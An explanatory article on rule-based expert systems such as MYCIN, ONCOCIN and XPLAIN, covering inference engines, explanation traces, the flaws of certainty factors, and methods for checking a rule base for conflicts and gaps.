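# Rule-based expert systems: why they are easy to audit and why they fail on messy data

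## What a rule-based expert system is

A rule-based expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying if-then rules written by specialists, or by programmers who interviewed them. It answers questions that would otherwise go to a specialist, such as which drug to give, why a machine has stopped or whether a family qualifies for a payment. Researchers built the first such systems in the 1960s and 1970s. Companies spent heavily on them in the 1980s, and rules of the same form now trigger alerts in hospitals, help prepare tax returns and flag suspicious bank transfers. Regulators find these systems easy to inspect because anyone with access can read the rules, trace a decision and look for gaps. They also have a long record of failing when the input is incomplete, miscoded or unlike anything their builders had in mind.

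### Facts, rules and the inference engine

A fact is a value the system holds about the current case, such as "age is 7". A rule is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". The full set of rules is the rule base; older texts use "knowledge base" for the rules together with stored tables. The inference engine is the program that matches rules to facts and draws the conclusions. It contains only the procedure for using rules, with nothing about medicine or tax. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book that Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe edited, treats the knowledge base and the engine as the two main parts of an expert system. Other programs are used to enter data, edit rules or explain results.

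An invented example shows the parts at work. A school district gives free bus passes to some young children, and its system has three rules:

1. If the child's age is under 8 and the distance to school is over 2 miles, conclude that the child lives beyond walking distance.
2. If the household receives income support, conclude that the household has a low income.
3. If the child lives beyond walking distance and the household has a low income, conclude that the child qualifies for a free pass.

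A clerk enters three facts about a girl: her age is 7, she lives 2.6 miles from school, and her household receives income support. Forward chaining means starting from the known facts and applying every rule whose conditions they meet. Rule 1 applies, so the engine adds the fact that she lives beyond walking distance. Rule 2 also applies, so it adds the fact that her household has a low income. Rule 3 requires both of these new facts, so it could not apply until the engine had added them. The engine now applies it and concludes that she qualifies, then stops because it has nothing further to add.

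Backward chaining means starting from a question and working back through the rules that could answer it. Here the clerk enters only the question of whether the girl qualifies. The engine finds that rule 3 could answer it, but that rule needs information about walking distance and income. Rule 1 covers walking distance and needs an age and a distance. No rule supplies those, so the program asks the clerk for both. It then reaches rule 2 in the same way, asks about income support, and arrives at the same pass.

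The two methods differ when the girl lives one mile from school. Rule 1 fails, rule 3 can no longer succeed, and the backward-chaining program ends without asking about income. Skipping questions helps when a busy person has to answer them. Forward chaining suits a system that receives its data in bulk.

In either direction, the engine can keep a trace, a record of which rules fired, on which facts, and in what order. The trace for the girl at 2.6 miles has three lines, and a parent could follow it. None of the three rules concludes that a child does not qualify, so a refusal means only that the system failed to prove that the child does. A child who lives next door to the school gets the same result as one whose distance the clerk left blank, unless the builder wrote something to tell the two cases apart.

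### MYCIN

MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began in the early 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections, made the approach famous. It was meant to judge whether an infection needed treatment, infer which organism was the likely cause, and pick a drug that suited both the organism and the patient. A laboratory usually needed 24 to 48 hours or more to identify the organism with certainty, and some patients were too ill to wait. The group also had evidence that physicians often chose treatments badly. In a 1972 study of 340 hospital patients on antimicrobials, a panel of experts judged 13% of the treatment decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational.

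The Stanford group first considered a program that would monitor prescriptions and warn of bad ones. This would have required linking three separate hospital computers, so they instead built MYCIN, a consultation program in which a physician typed in the answers. Everything later written about MYCIN therefore concerns a system whose rules received patient information through a trained person, not directly from the records.

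The program stored each fact as an object, an attribute and a value. For example, the object could be a culture, the attribute its site and the value the throat. Each fact also had a certainty factor, a number between -1 and 1 that measured how strongly the evidence supported or opposed it. William van Melle gives a typical rule in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*: if the organism is gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence, with a certainty factor of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. The rule base grew to about 500 such rules, which the engine applied mainly by backward chaining.

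One sample MYCIN consultation concerns a 55-year-old man with a gram-negative rod in his blood. The physician enters the organism's identity as unknown and misspells "blood", and the program corrects the spelling. After about fifty questions, MYCIN prints four likely organisms and recommends one drug, gentamicin, to cover them all. Van Melle explains that when a physician could not supply a piece of information, the program ignored the rule that needed it.

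MYCIN could choose only from a list of 120 organisms, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the same book. Rules linked 25 of them directly to evidence, and the program identified the others using tables or earlier cultures. The group added fungi and viruses only when it extended the program to meningitis.

MYCIN's developers had intended to test it on hospital wards but never did. They retired its infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978, even though the program had done well in evaluations, and said they did so because they had learned how difficult it was to bring such a program into clinical use. MYCIN is therefore good evidence of what rules can do with input that a physician has prepared, but poor evidence of how they perform on a working ward.

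### Rules, program code and learned trees

Nearly every program contains conditions and consequences, so if-then form alone does not make a program an expert system. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, use a payroll program to show the difference. Such a program contains knowledge of accounting and tax, but ordinarily that knowledge is mixed into the procedure for producing pay slips. Someone who wanted tax advice from it, such as the effect of claiming two more deductions, would have to recode it. With an explicit knowledge base, the same tax rules could be used for both payroll and advice. The separation helps an auditor more directly, because the policy is in one place instead of scattered through the steps of a calculation. Bobrow and colleagues concede that the boundary is imprecise, and MYCIN's rules were themselves executable code in the programming language LISP.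 Their uniform style made them readable, because it let a program translate them into English.

A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in an answer, and van Melle described MYCIN's rule base as an implicit decision tree. A learned tree differs from a rule-based expert system in that an algorithm chooses its tests, searching past cases for those that best separate one outcome from another. Such tools existed by the 1980s, and *Expert systems* (Shadbolt, 1989) lists programs that induced rules from worked examples. A small learned tree is as easy to read as a set of hand-written rules, but if it splits applicants at age 41, the only reason available is that 41 fitted the data.

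A hand-written rule has an author who had a reason for writing it, and MYCIN's rule format included slots for recording the author and the reason. This advantage is limited because, as *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges, the rules put very different kinds of claim in the same form. It is true by definition that *E. coli* is a gram-negative rod, but it is only a rule of thumb that giving drugs to children by mouth is less reliable than injecting them. A reader who sees only a rule's conditions and conclusion cannot tell which kind of claim it makes.

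### From DENDRAL to the end of the boom

MYCIN grew out of DENDRAL, which Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum started in the mid-1960s. DENDRAL used data from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks up molecules with electrons, to work out possible structures for an unknown organic compound. Its success persuaded the Stanford researchers that detailed knowledge of one subject mattered more than a powerful general method of reasoning. But much of DENDRAL's chemistry was still written as program procedures, and with MYCIN the researchers wanted to see whether they could write all of a program's subject knowledge as rules.

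If MYCIN's engine contained no medical knowledge, it should also work with rules from other fields. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes how van Melle tested this in the autumn of 1974. Using the service manual for a 1975 Pontiac, he wrote fifteen rules for diagnosing a faulty car horn, and the engine ran them. The test also exposed a few traces of medicine in the code, such as the word "organism" used to mean "cause". This work led to EMYCIN ("essential MYCIN"), the first well-known shell, meaning an inference engine that a buyer could fill with rules on any subject.

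Shells soon ran on cheap personal computers, and investment followed. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. Governments also invested, including Britain through its £350 million Alvey programme, partly because they feared Japan's Fifth Generation computing project. Many of the systems were modest. Shadbolt quotes the computer scientist Alan Bundy, who in 1987 described the typical British system as fewer than 100 rules for diagnosing faults in one piece of equipment.

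The market for expert systems did not last. In his Communications of the ACM column *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, the historian Thomas Haigh observes that companies bought software to automate expertise and then had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 Digital Equipment Corporation had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, including XCON, the industry's showpiece, which configured computer orders. Few firms could afford that. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, notes that a market forecast at $4 billion proved an order of magnitude smaller. A telephone survey of commercial systems from a 1987 catalogue found that most had fallen out of use by 1992, though about a third were still thriving. The technique survived under other names. According to Senator, the leading specialist vendors have all gone, but rule processing became a feature of Oracle and other ordinary database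 software.

### Where the rules are now

Medicine still uses rule-based expert systems more openly than other fields do. *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* (2025) reports that most software that advises clinicians at the point of care consists of such systems, which display alerts. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (2026) describes how most American hospitals installed a commercial knowledge base for drug alerts, then chose locally which alerts to switch on. These systems are now usually called "rule engines", a name that *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* (Alnattah, Jajroudi and colleagues, 2025) traces to the "business rules" trade, which split from artificial intelligence in the mid to late 1980s.

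Tax and benefit calculators do the same work for the public. Direct File, a free filing tool that the US tax agency offered until 2025, was built around a rules engine called the Fact Graph. *Direct File, fact graph, and a new way of building civic technology* (Thomas, Given and Zucker, 2026) shows how the engine decided which questions to ask. To qualify for one tax credit, a child must live with the claimant and must also be under 19, a full-time student under 24, or disabled at any age. If a taxpayer enters the child's age as 17, the program still has to ask where the child lives but can skip the question about studies. If the taxpayer corrects the age to 22, the program has to ask about studies after all. This sequence follows from the rules, so no programmer had to script it. Thomas, Given and Zucker helped build the tool and want to see it revived, but the code is public and its components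 are still used in successor products.

Banks use rules and fixed thresholds to flag transactions that might be money laundering. The consultancy EY says in *How AI is reshaping the future of transaction monitoring* that this approach is still widely used and causes large numbers of false alarms. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, has encouraged the industry to move from "traditional rules-based programmes" towards methods that include machine learning.

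### Readable rules and messy data

An audit is a check by someone other than the builder that the system decides as it should. An auditor could do much of this for the bus-pass system in a minute, without any data. For example, Rule 1 covers only children under 8, so a nine-year-old who lives ten miles from school can never get a pass. The auditor can then ask the district whether it intended this.

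Messy data is input that is missing, miscoded, inconsistent, in free text, or dependent on context for its meaning. Suppose a boy of 7 on income support lives 1.5 miles from school and the clerk enters the distance in kilometres, as 2.4. Rule 1 fires, the boy gets a pass he should not have, and the trace shows no error. Or suppose a girl whose parents have separated spends half of each week at each parent's address. The form has room for only one distance and no rule mentions a second home, but the engine still returns an answer. Brittleness is this tendency to fail just outside the cases the builders foresaw, usually without warning.

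The property that makes these systems readable arguably also makes them fail on messy data. A rule is easy to read because it tests only a few named values, so anything in the record that the rules don't name cannot affect the result. *Major Lessons from This Work* comes close to making this a condition of use, saying that a suitable problem fits a "closed world" whose vocabulary covers the problem but stays reasonably small. But MYCIN corrected spelling, accepted "unknown" as an answer and used degrees of certainty, and its rules remained readable. The mistake over kilometres also happened before any rule ran, and it could have misled a statistical model just as easily. Whether readability is to blame therefore depends largely on how many failures begin in the rules and how many begin earlier, when a person or program turns a case into facts.

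## How a single conclusion can be traced and checked

When an expert system gives a wrong answer, someone has to find out whether a rule or a fact was wrong. A clerk can do this by eye for a system with three rules about bus passes. MYCIN had far too many rules for that, so its builders added commands for tracing a conclusion back one step at a time.

The WHY command began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, Shortliffe added a command called RULE that displayed, in LISP, the rule behind the question the program had just asked. The group then realised that an English version would give a physician at least part of the reason for the question. In 1973 Anthony Gorry, whose MIT group was building programs for kidney disease, argued that a medical program must lay out its steps and facts so that an expert could correct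 them. Randall Davis, who had by then joined the Stanford group, renamed RULE to WHY and added a companion command, HOW. When the Stanford group later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for such a program.

### WHY and HOW

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation that has reached its fifteenth question. MYCIN is trying to identify a bacterium, which it labels ORGANISM-1, and asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, and it displays RULE037. Slightly shortened, the rule reads:

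If

1. the gram stain of the organism is gramneg,
2. the morphology of the organism is rod,
3. the aerobicity of the organism is facultative, and
4. the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital,

then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that its category is enterobacteriaceae.

"Facultative" means the organism can live with or without oxygen. The enterobacteriaceae are a large family of bacteria, many of which live in the gut. MYCIN marks the first three premises as already established and the fourth as not yet established. If the user enters WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and explains that it needs the category to determine the organism's identity. It then displays RULE003, which links the two.

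The HOW command traces the reasoning in the other direction. The physician types HOW 1.3 to ask how the program established the third premise, and learns that RULE027 gave "facultative" a certainty of 0.8 and "anaerobic" 0.2. If the physician types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question. Chains like this one end in an answer that somebody typed, so if the physician had misread the stain, the trace would not reveal the mistake.

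Both commands read from what the group called the history tree. For each goal, MYCIN stored the question it had asked or the rules it had tried, whether each rule had succeeded, and if not, why. When a rule needed a fact that MYCIN lacked, finding that fact became a new goal on a branch below. In this consultation, the identity of the organism is at the top, its category is one level down, and the question about the hospital is below that. WHY moves up the tree, and a user who repeats it enough times reaches the top goal.

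Because the tree includes failures, MYCIN could also explain why it had not drawn a conclusion. When one user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN named RULE033, the only rule that could have supported streptococcus, and explained that it had never tried the rule because streptococci are round and this organism was a rod. In the bus-pass system, such a record would distinguish a child who lives next door to the school from one whose distance the clerk left blank.

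MYCIN's explanations also matched the rules it ran. Scott and colleagues describe how the group built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template. MYCIN generated its English from the same code that it ran, so a programmer who changed a rule also changed its explanation. Explanations that a programmer writes separately and stores as text are not tied to the program in this way, and neither are the reasons a language model generates for its own answers.

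### Finding the rule at fault

A single answer can settle more than the person giving it realises. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reproduces a MYCIN consultation in which question 23 is whether J. Smith, who has meningitis, is a "compromised host", meaning a patient with weakened defences against infection. The physician types WHY three times and moves up through three rules. If Smith is not a compromised host, he is definitely not immunosuppressed. If he is not immunosuppressed, he has definitely not received corticosteroids. If he is receiving corticosteroids and the meningitis is bacterial, there is evidence for *E. coli* and two other organisms. The physician then answers no, so MYCIN concludes with full certainty that Smith has had no corticosteroids, and the rule linking them to the three organisms fails.

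Suppose Smith had been taking steroids, but the physician had not thought of them as weakening him. The program would have stored a false statement about his medication that nobody had entered. A list of the physician's answers would not reveal the error, but the trace shows which two rules the program used to infer "no steroids" from "not a compromised host". A specialist can then decide whether those rules are too strong.

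An auditor with a trace can test this suspicion. The engine is deterministic, so the same answers and rules always give the same result. The auditor first reruns the case unchanged to confirm this, then changes only the answer to question 23 and checks whether the recommended drug changes. If a rule is at fault, its AUTHOR slot, if filled in, gives the name of the person to ask. These checks require the rule base as it stood on the day of the decision, so an organisation that overwrites its rules without keeping old versions can no longer repeat the case.

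TEIRESIAS, the program that Davis wrote for his thesis, combined these steps for the specialists who supplied MYCIN's rules. An expert who disagreed with a conclusion told the program and used it to work back through the history tree. If MYCIN had reached a wrong conclusion, TEIRESIAS displayed the rules responsible and prompted the expert to identify the faulty one. If MYCIN had missed a conclusion, TEIRESIAS displayed the rules that might have produced it and the premise that had failed in each. The expert typed a correction in stylised English, approved the program's translation, and watched MYCIN rerun the case.

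TEIRESIAS also compared new rules with "rule models", summaries it compiled automatically from the existing rules. The model for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, for instance, recorded that most rules that identify an organism as this species mention the site of the culture, the gram stain and the shape of the organism, and that stain and shape tend to occur together. If an expert wrote a rule that mentioned the stain but not the shape, TEIRESIAS could suggest adding the shape. This check is useful for catching slips, but it can't catch something that all the existing rules leave out.

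The method also needs an expert who already knows that the answer is wrong. A fix for one case can cause an error in another, which a single trace will not show. Finding such errors requires checking the whole rule base.

### The arithmetic of certainty

MYCIN's traces contain numbers as well as rules, and checking a conclusion means checking both. A rule contributes its own certainty factor multiplied by that of its least certain premise. The *Bacteroides* rule has a factor of 0.6, so if the stain and the shape are certain but "anaerobic" has only 0.5, the rule contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A rule fails if any premise has a factor of 0.2 or less. MYCIN's developers introduced this threshold to spare physicians pointless questions, and some rule writers then chose their factors with the threshold in mind.

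When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y*, the total is *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). Two rules that contribute 0.4 each give 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.64. The second rule removes 40% of the doubt that the first one left. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total cannot exceed 1.

An auditor can work backwards through this formula to find how much a rule contributed. To explain its conclusion that an organism was *E. coli*, MYCIN listed three rules, with running totals of 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. The third rule must have contributed about 0.42, since 0.55 + 0.42 × 0.45 is 0.74. The same display shows that the physician had suggested *E. coli* at question 9, with a certainty of 0.3, so the final figure may partly reflect the physician's guess.

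MYCIN at first kept separate totals for the evidence for and against a conclusion, and subtracted the second from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in which the MYCIN group reviews its own model, describes a case in which eight or nine rules support a hypothesis, for a total of 0.999. One opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 reduces this to 0.199, just under the threshold, so the program discards the hypothesis. Anyone who read the traces could see the mistake, because nearly all the evidence favoured the hypothesis. From about 1977 the group divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals, which gives 0.99 in this case.

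Double counting is harder to see. Suppose a patient's fever is entered twice, once as the answer "febrile" and once as a temperature reading. Two rules use these entries, and each contributes 0.4 to the same conclusion. MYCIN computes 0.64, as it would for two separate findings, but the total should stay at 0.4 because both entries report the same fever. In the trace, both rules are sound and both facts are true. A reader who knows that both entries came from one thermometer can spot the error, but the program cannot.

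*Major Lessons from This Work* admits that nothing inside the system prevented this. The group even wanted some overlap between rules, because a patient's record usually lacks some test results and a second line of reasoning could compensate. It put related findings into a single rule where possible and lowered the factors on rules that overlapped. However, a lowered factor that suits a patient with both findings is too low for a patient with only one. Weak evidence also accumulated quickly, since ten rules at 0.1 each bring the total to 0.65.

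### The hidden assumption of independence

The group had offered certainty factors as an alternative to probability theory because probability theory seemed to require more numbers than a physician could supply. Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that much of the scheme can be derived from probability theory. The formula for combining evidence follows from the standard laws if the findings are statistically independent, meaning that the presence of one does not make another more or less likely. Adams's version of this condition must hold both in the whole population and among patients who have the disease.

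That condition restricts the factors far more than the physicians writing the rules could have guessed. In one of Adams's examples, a disease affects one person in eleven, and a first finding supports it with a strength of 0.7. Any second, independent finding can have a strength of at most about 0.04, because a higher value would push the probability of the disease above 1. The physicians chose MYCIN's factors one rule at a time, and nobody checked them against such limits.

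Adams also showed that the less probable of two diagnoses can receive the higher certainty factor. The group had defined a positive factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If the evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9, it removes half of the remaining 0.2, and the factor is 0.5. If it raises another from 0.2 to 0.8, it removes three quarters of the remaining 0.8, and the factor is 0.75. A program that ranks by certainty factor will rank the second hypothesis above the first, although the first is more probable.

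Heckerman proved a result in 1986, which he explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model* (2016), that makes the double counting easy to follow. A certainty factor can stand for a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the ratio is *λ*, a positive factor equals (*λ* − 1)/*λ*, so 0.4 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.67. Independent pieces of evidence multiply their ratios, and 1.67 × 1.67 is about 2.78, which converts back to 0.64. Counting one fever twice multiplies its ratio by itself, as if it were two independent pieces of evidence. The 1986 paper, *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, adds that the MYCIN group's definition of the factor was inconsistent with its own formulas for combining factors.

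Heckerman uses the Chernobyl disaster as an example. Someone hears on the radio and television and reads in a newspaper that thousands of people have died, and becomes nearly sure of it. If the person then learns that all three reports came from one source, their confidence should fall, but certainty factors give the same total whether the reports came from one source or three.

The trouble extends beyond repeated evidence. Heckerman imagines a man whose neighbours phone to say his burglar alarm is ringing. One rule treats an alarm as strong evidence of a burglary, with a factor of 0.99. The man then remembers that earthquakes can set the alarm off, and the radio reports an earthquake. He is now more certain that the alarm rang but much less worried about a burglary. The rules instead make a burglary more certain, because the earthquake increases certainty in the alarm, which increases certainty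 in the burglary. No rule about alarms can be right on its own here, because what an alarm implies depends on why one believes it rang.

This result is the most uncomfortable for an auditor, who could approve every rule in the alarm example separately and still approve a system that reasons badly. People can read rules one at a time because each rule is supposed to hold whatever else is true. Strict logical rules have that property, but Heckerman shows that rules expressing uncertain evidence often lack it. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Shortliffe, who had helped to invent certainty factors, joins Heckerman in recommending instead a graph based on probability theory, in which the builder states which facts depend on which.

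MYCIN still gave good advice. Adams thought it probably avoided the difficulties because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. It also didn't need to identify a single organism, since it recommended drugs to cover a group of likely ones. The MYCIN group tested how much the exact numbers mattered and found that experts needed only four or five grades of certainty. An auditor of the *E. coli* consultation can therefore rely on the gap between *E. coli* at 0.74 and salmonella at 0.02, but should not treat the gap between *E. coli* and *Bacteroides* at 0.70 as meaningful.

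A single certainty factor could combine a judgement about probability with one about risk, and readers cannot separate the two from the trace. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that the experts gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight in burned patients because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics.

### What the trace leaves out

William Clancey, who helped write MYCIN's explanation system, built a program called GUIDON that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. He had expected the existing explanations to do most of the teaching, but they were of little use to students. MYCIN could show which rule it had used, but it had no information about why the rule was right.

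His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8. The trace can show that this rule fired and that the patient is 6, but neither the trace nor the rule explains why age matters. Tetracycline binds to the minerals in growing bone and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth, which people do not want. A physician needs to know this to judge when to break the rule. If a child had a dangerous infection and no other drug would work, stained teeth might be acceptable.

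Clancey did not blame the experts for leaving the steps out. Physicians often struggled to justify rules they followed every day, because the steps behind a rule are nearly always the same and nobody needs to go through them for each patient. An explanation also has no natural stopping point, since every step can be broken into finer ones, down to the chemistry of bonding. A satisfying reason may also be false, as with the one medical students long used to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. They pictured the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited that account, but it still helps people remember a sound rule.

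*Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that the uniform rule format mixed chance associations with causes, as well as definitions with rules of thumb. For example, left-handed people at a particular hospital might have had proportionally more *E. coli* infections than right-handed people. Written as a rule, this would look just like the statement that streptomycin can cause deafness. Unlike the streptomycin rule, the infection rule might well fail at another hospital, so an auditor short of time should test that one against patient records. A rule's JUSTIFICATION slot could note whether it described a cause or a chance association, but the program could not reason with the slot's plain text.

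MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids simply because the alcoholism rule was RULE535 and the steroids rule was RULE543. The order of conditions within a rule, however, was often deliberate. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, so that the program would not ask about a small child's drinking. The age condition has little to do with the bacteria, but the trace prints both conditions as if they were medical evidence of the same kind. A newcomer who rearranged the rules could spoil the order of the questions without changing the logic, and Clancey reports that people other than the original authors found the rules hard to modify.

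Clancey's own remedy was to add reasons to the existing rules. He took 40 rules for bacterial meningitis and restated their findings as steps in an infection, such as an organism entering the body and travelling to the infected site. A small program could then explain that alcoholism matters because it weakens the body's defences and lets organisms from the mouth reach the lungs.

### XPLAIN

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) proposes starting with the reasons for a program's steps and deriving the program from them. Its test case is an advisory program for digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its poisonous one. In 1979, William Swartout recorded medical students and fellows using the program and noted their questions. Some asked how it arrived at a number, while others asked why a step made sense. One user, for example, asked why it recommended temporarily lowering the dose.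 The patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The old program could answer only the first kind of question. For example, its explanation for requesting the patient's calcium level was only that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium.

XPLAIN wrote the advisory program from two stores of knowledge. The domain model held causal facts, for example that low potassium and too much digitalis each make parts of the heart more likely to fire out of turn, which can cause a fatal disturbance of rhythm. The other store held principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug to patients who have a finding that worsens one of the drug's dangerous effects. XPLAIN searched the causal facts for findings that fit this principle and found low potassium and high calcium. It then wrote a check for each and recorded how it had derived them. A user who asked why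 the new program needed the potassium level received the causal explanation and the reason for reducing the dose.

The derivation also exposed a medical error. The old program had treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as a cause of increased sensitivity to digitalis, and it multiplied the dose by 0.67. Its trace had shown this step accurately every time. XPLAIN could not derive the step from the causal facts because myxedema did not add to the drug's effect in the way the principle required. Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so it belonged in the part of the program that calculates how fast the drug leaves the body. This is good evidence that deriving rules from stated reasons can catch mistakes that an accurate trace repeats.

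XPLAIN's success was limited in scope. Swartout used it to rebuild major portions of the digitalis program, but not all of it, and he supports his claim of better explanations with sample answers. The derivations justify the direction of a change more than its size. When serum calcium is high, the new program multiplies the dose by 0.8, reducing 0.25 to 0.20, but the causal facts contain no numbers, so the developer had to supply any constants XPLAIN needed. The approach also requires a field in which someone can write down the causes. This was possible for digitalis, but many of MYCIN's rules recorded only that two things tend to occur together, and there was no deeper account from which to derive them.

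Swartout's recordings also included questions about what the program's terms meant, which XPLAIN did not attempt to answer. One user had to tell the program whether a patient's renal function was stable. The patient's kidneys were working abnormally but not getting worse, and the user was not sure whether that counted as stable. It did count, so a user who guessed otherwise would have entered a false fact, and XPLAIN would still have justified every step that followed from it.

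## How a whole set of rules can be checked for gaps and contradictions

A trace covers only one decision. Finding rules that contradict one another, or cases that no rule covers, requires comparing all the rules, and a program can do much of this without data about patients or applicants. The first well-known program of this kind checked ONCOCIN, a Stanford expert system that advised physicians on cancer patients receiving experimental treatments. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described the program in 1982 in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*.

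### Four kinds of anomaly

An anomaly is a pattern in the rules that suggests an error. The ONCOCIN checker looked for four kinds of anomaly. A few invented additions to the bus-pass rules can illustrate them.

Two rules conflict if both can apply to the same case but give contradictory results. Suppose the school district gives a pass to every child in foster care and refuses one to every child at a private school. The rules conflict for a foster child at a private school, and the district may not notice until such a child applies.

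Redundancy means that two rules apply to the same case and give the same result, as when a clerk enters the foster-care rule twice. Subsumption is redundancy in which one rule has extra conditions. For example, a rule that gives passes to foster children under 8 adds nothing if another rule already gives passes to all foster children. A rule is missing when no rule gives an answer for a case that requires one.

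Of the first three, only conflict is certain to be an error. A duplicate does no harm in a system that stops at the first rule to succeed, unless someone later edits one copy and not the other. In a system with certainty factors, a duplicate causes the same evidence to be counted twice. An expert may write a subsumed rule on purpose, to give a conclusion a little more weight in the narrower case. An apparent gap may not be an error either, because some combinations of conditions never occur. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the paper, gives the examples of pregnant men and alcoholic infants. The checker therefore listed possible errors for an expert to judge.

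### The cytoxan table

ONCOCIN's rules were easier to check than MYCIN's. Each rule set the value of one quantity in a stated context, such as one drug within a particular drug combination, and every value was certain. The checker collected all the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, listed their conditions, and made a table of every combination of those conditions.

Suwa and colleagues demonstrate this on the dose of cytoxan, a chemotherapy drug, in a combination called CVP. A developer had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether the changes had caused errors. The seven rules for this dose use three conditions: whether the patient's blood counts are good enough to avoid a dose reduction, the number of the current chemotherapy cycle, and the number of cycles since significant radiation. Both cycle numbers could take many values, but the rules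 mention only the value 1, so the checker sorted each into "1" and "other". Three conditions with two values each give eight combinations.

| Combination | Blood counts | Chemotherapy cycle | Cycles since radiation | Rules that apply | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | good | 1 | 1 | 80, default 76 | none |
| C2 | low | 1 | 1 | 667, 67 | redundancy |
| C3 | good | 1 | other | default 76 | none |
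| C4 | low | 1 | other | no rule | missing rule |
| C5 | good | other | 1 | 82, default 76 | none |
| C6 | low | other | 1 | 600, 69 | conflict |
| C7 | good | other | other | default 76 | none |
| C8 | low | other | other | no rule | missing rule |

In C1, rule 80 sets the dose at 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface, while rule 76 adds 50 to the previous dose. The results differ, but the checker reports no conflict because rule 76 is a default, which the engine tries only after all the ordinary rules have failed. An auditor who had the rules but did not know this would have reported a false conflict.

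The conflict in C6 is real, because rules 69 and 600 treat the same patients differently. These patients have low blood counts, so rule 69 reduces their dose. Rule 600 gives them the smaller of 250 milligrams and their previous dose, with no reduction for the blood counts. Rule 82 gives the same amount to patients whose counts are good, so rule 600 may have the wrong blood-count condition. ONCOCIN stopped at the first ordinary rule that succeeded, so the dose would have depended on whether it tried rule 69 or rule 600 first. A trace of that decision would have shown one of these rules firing on correct facts, but it would not have shown the other.

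C4 and C8 both describe patients with low counts who are not in their first cycle after radiation. The default rule requires good counts, so no rule gives these patients a dose. The two combinations differ only in the chemotherapy cycle, so one new rule that ignored the cycle could cover both. The checker, however, treated them as separate gaps and could draft a rule for each in English, leaving the dose blank for the expert to fill in.

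The Stanford group ran the checker repeatedly while building ONCOCIN, and it found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, which usually arose because someone had given a rule the wrong context and so put it in the wrong table. Once, it proposed a rule for a combination of conditions that made no medical sense. The discussion that followed showed that several yes-or-no conditions were different values of a single condition and would be clearer written that way. Both the programmers and the specialists found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules. Suwa and colleagues do not say how many errors the checker found, so this is a report of the builders' experience rather than a measurement.

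### Larger rule bases

Checking every pair in a set of *n* rules for contradictions takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. A computer can easily handle the 4,950 comparisons needed for 100 rules or the 499,500 needed for 1,000. Gaps are harder to find because each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations to check. Three conditions give 8 combinations, and twenty give 1,048,576, which is too many for a specialist to review.

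ONCOCIN avoided this problem because its contexts divided the rules into small tables. Many rule bases don't divide so neatly. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, mention two of their own, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which more than 90% of the rules set the same quantity. In another rule base, 144 rules used 49 conditions with three possible values each, so a full table would have 3<sup>49</sup> rows, about 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

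The ONCOCIN checker also missed errors caused by chains of rules. In the bus-pass system, rule 3 grants a pass by combining the conclusions of rules 1 and 2. Suppose someone adds a fourth rule that grants a pass to any child under 8 who lives more than 2 miles away in a household on income support. The fourth rule is redundant, but it shares no condition with rule 3, so comparing the two directly doesn't show the redundancy.

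KB-Reducer, a program that AT&T Bell Laboratories developed in 1987, handled chains of rules by working out which sets of input facts could lead to each conclusion. In the free pass example, rule 3 and the fourth rule both reduce to the same facts about age, distance and income support, which reveals the redundancy. The method also finds conflicts, where one set of facts leads to two incompatible conclusions. It was slow on the computers of the time. A full check of 570 rules took ten hours and generated 35,000 sets of facts.

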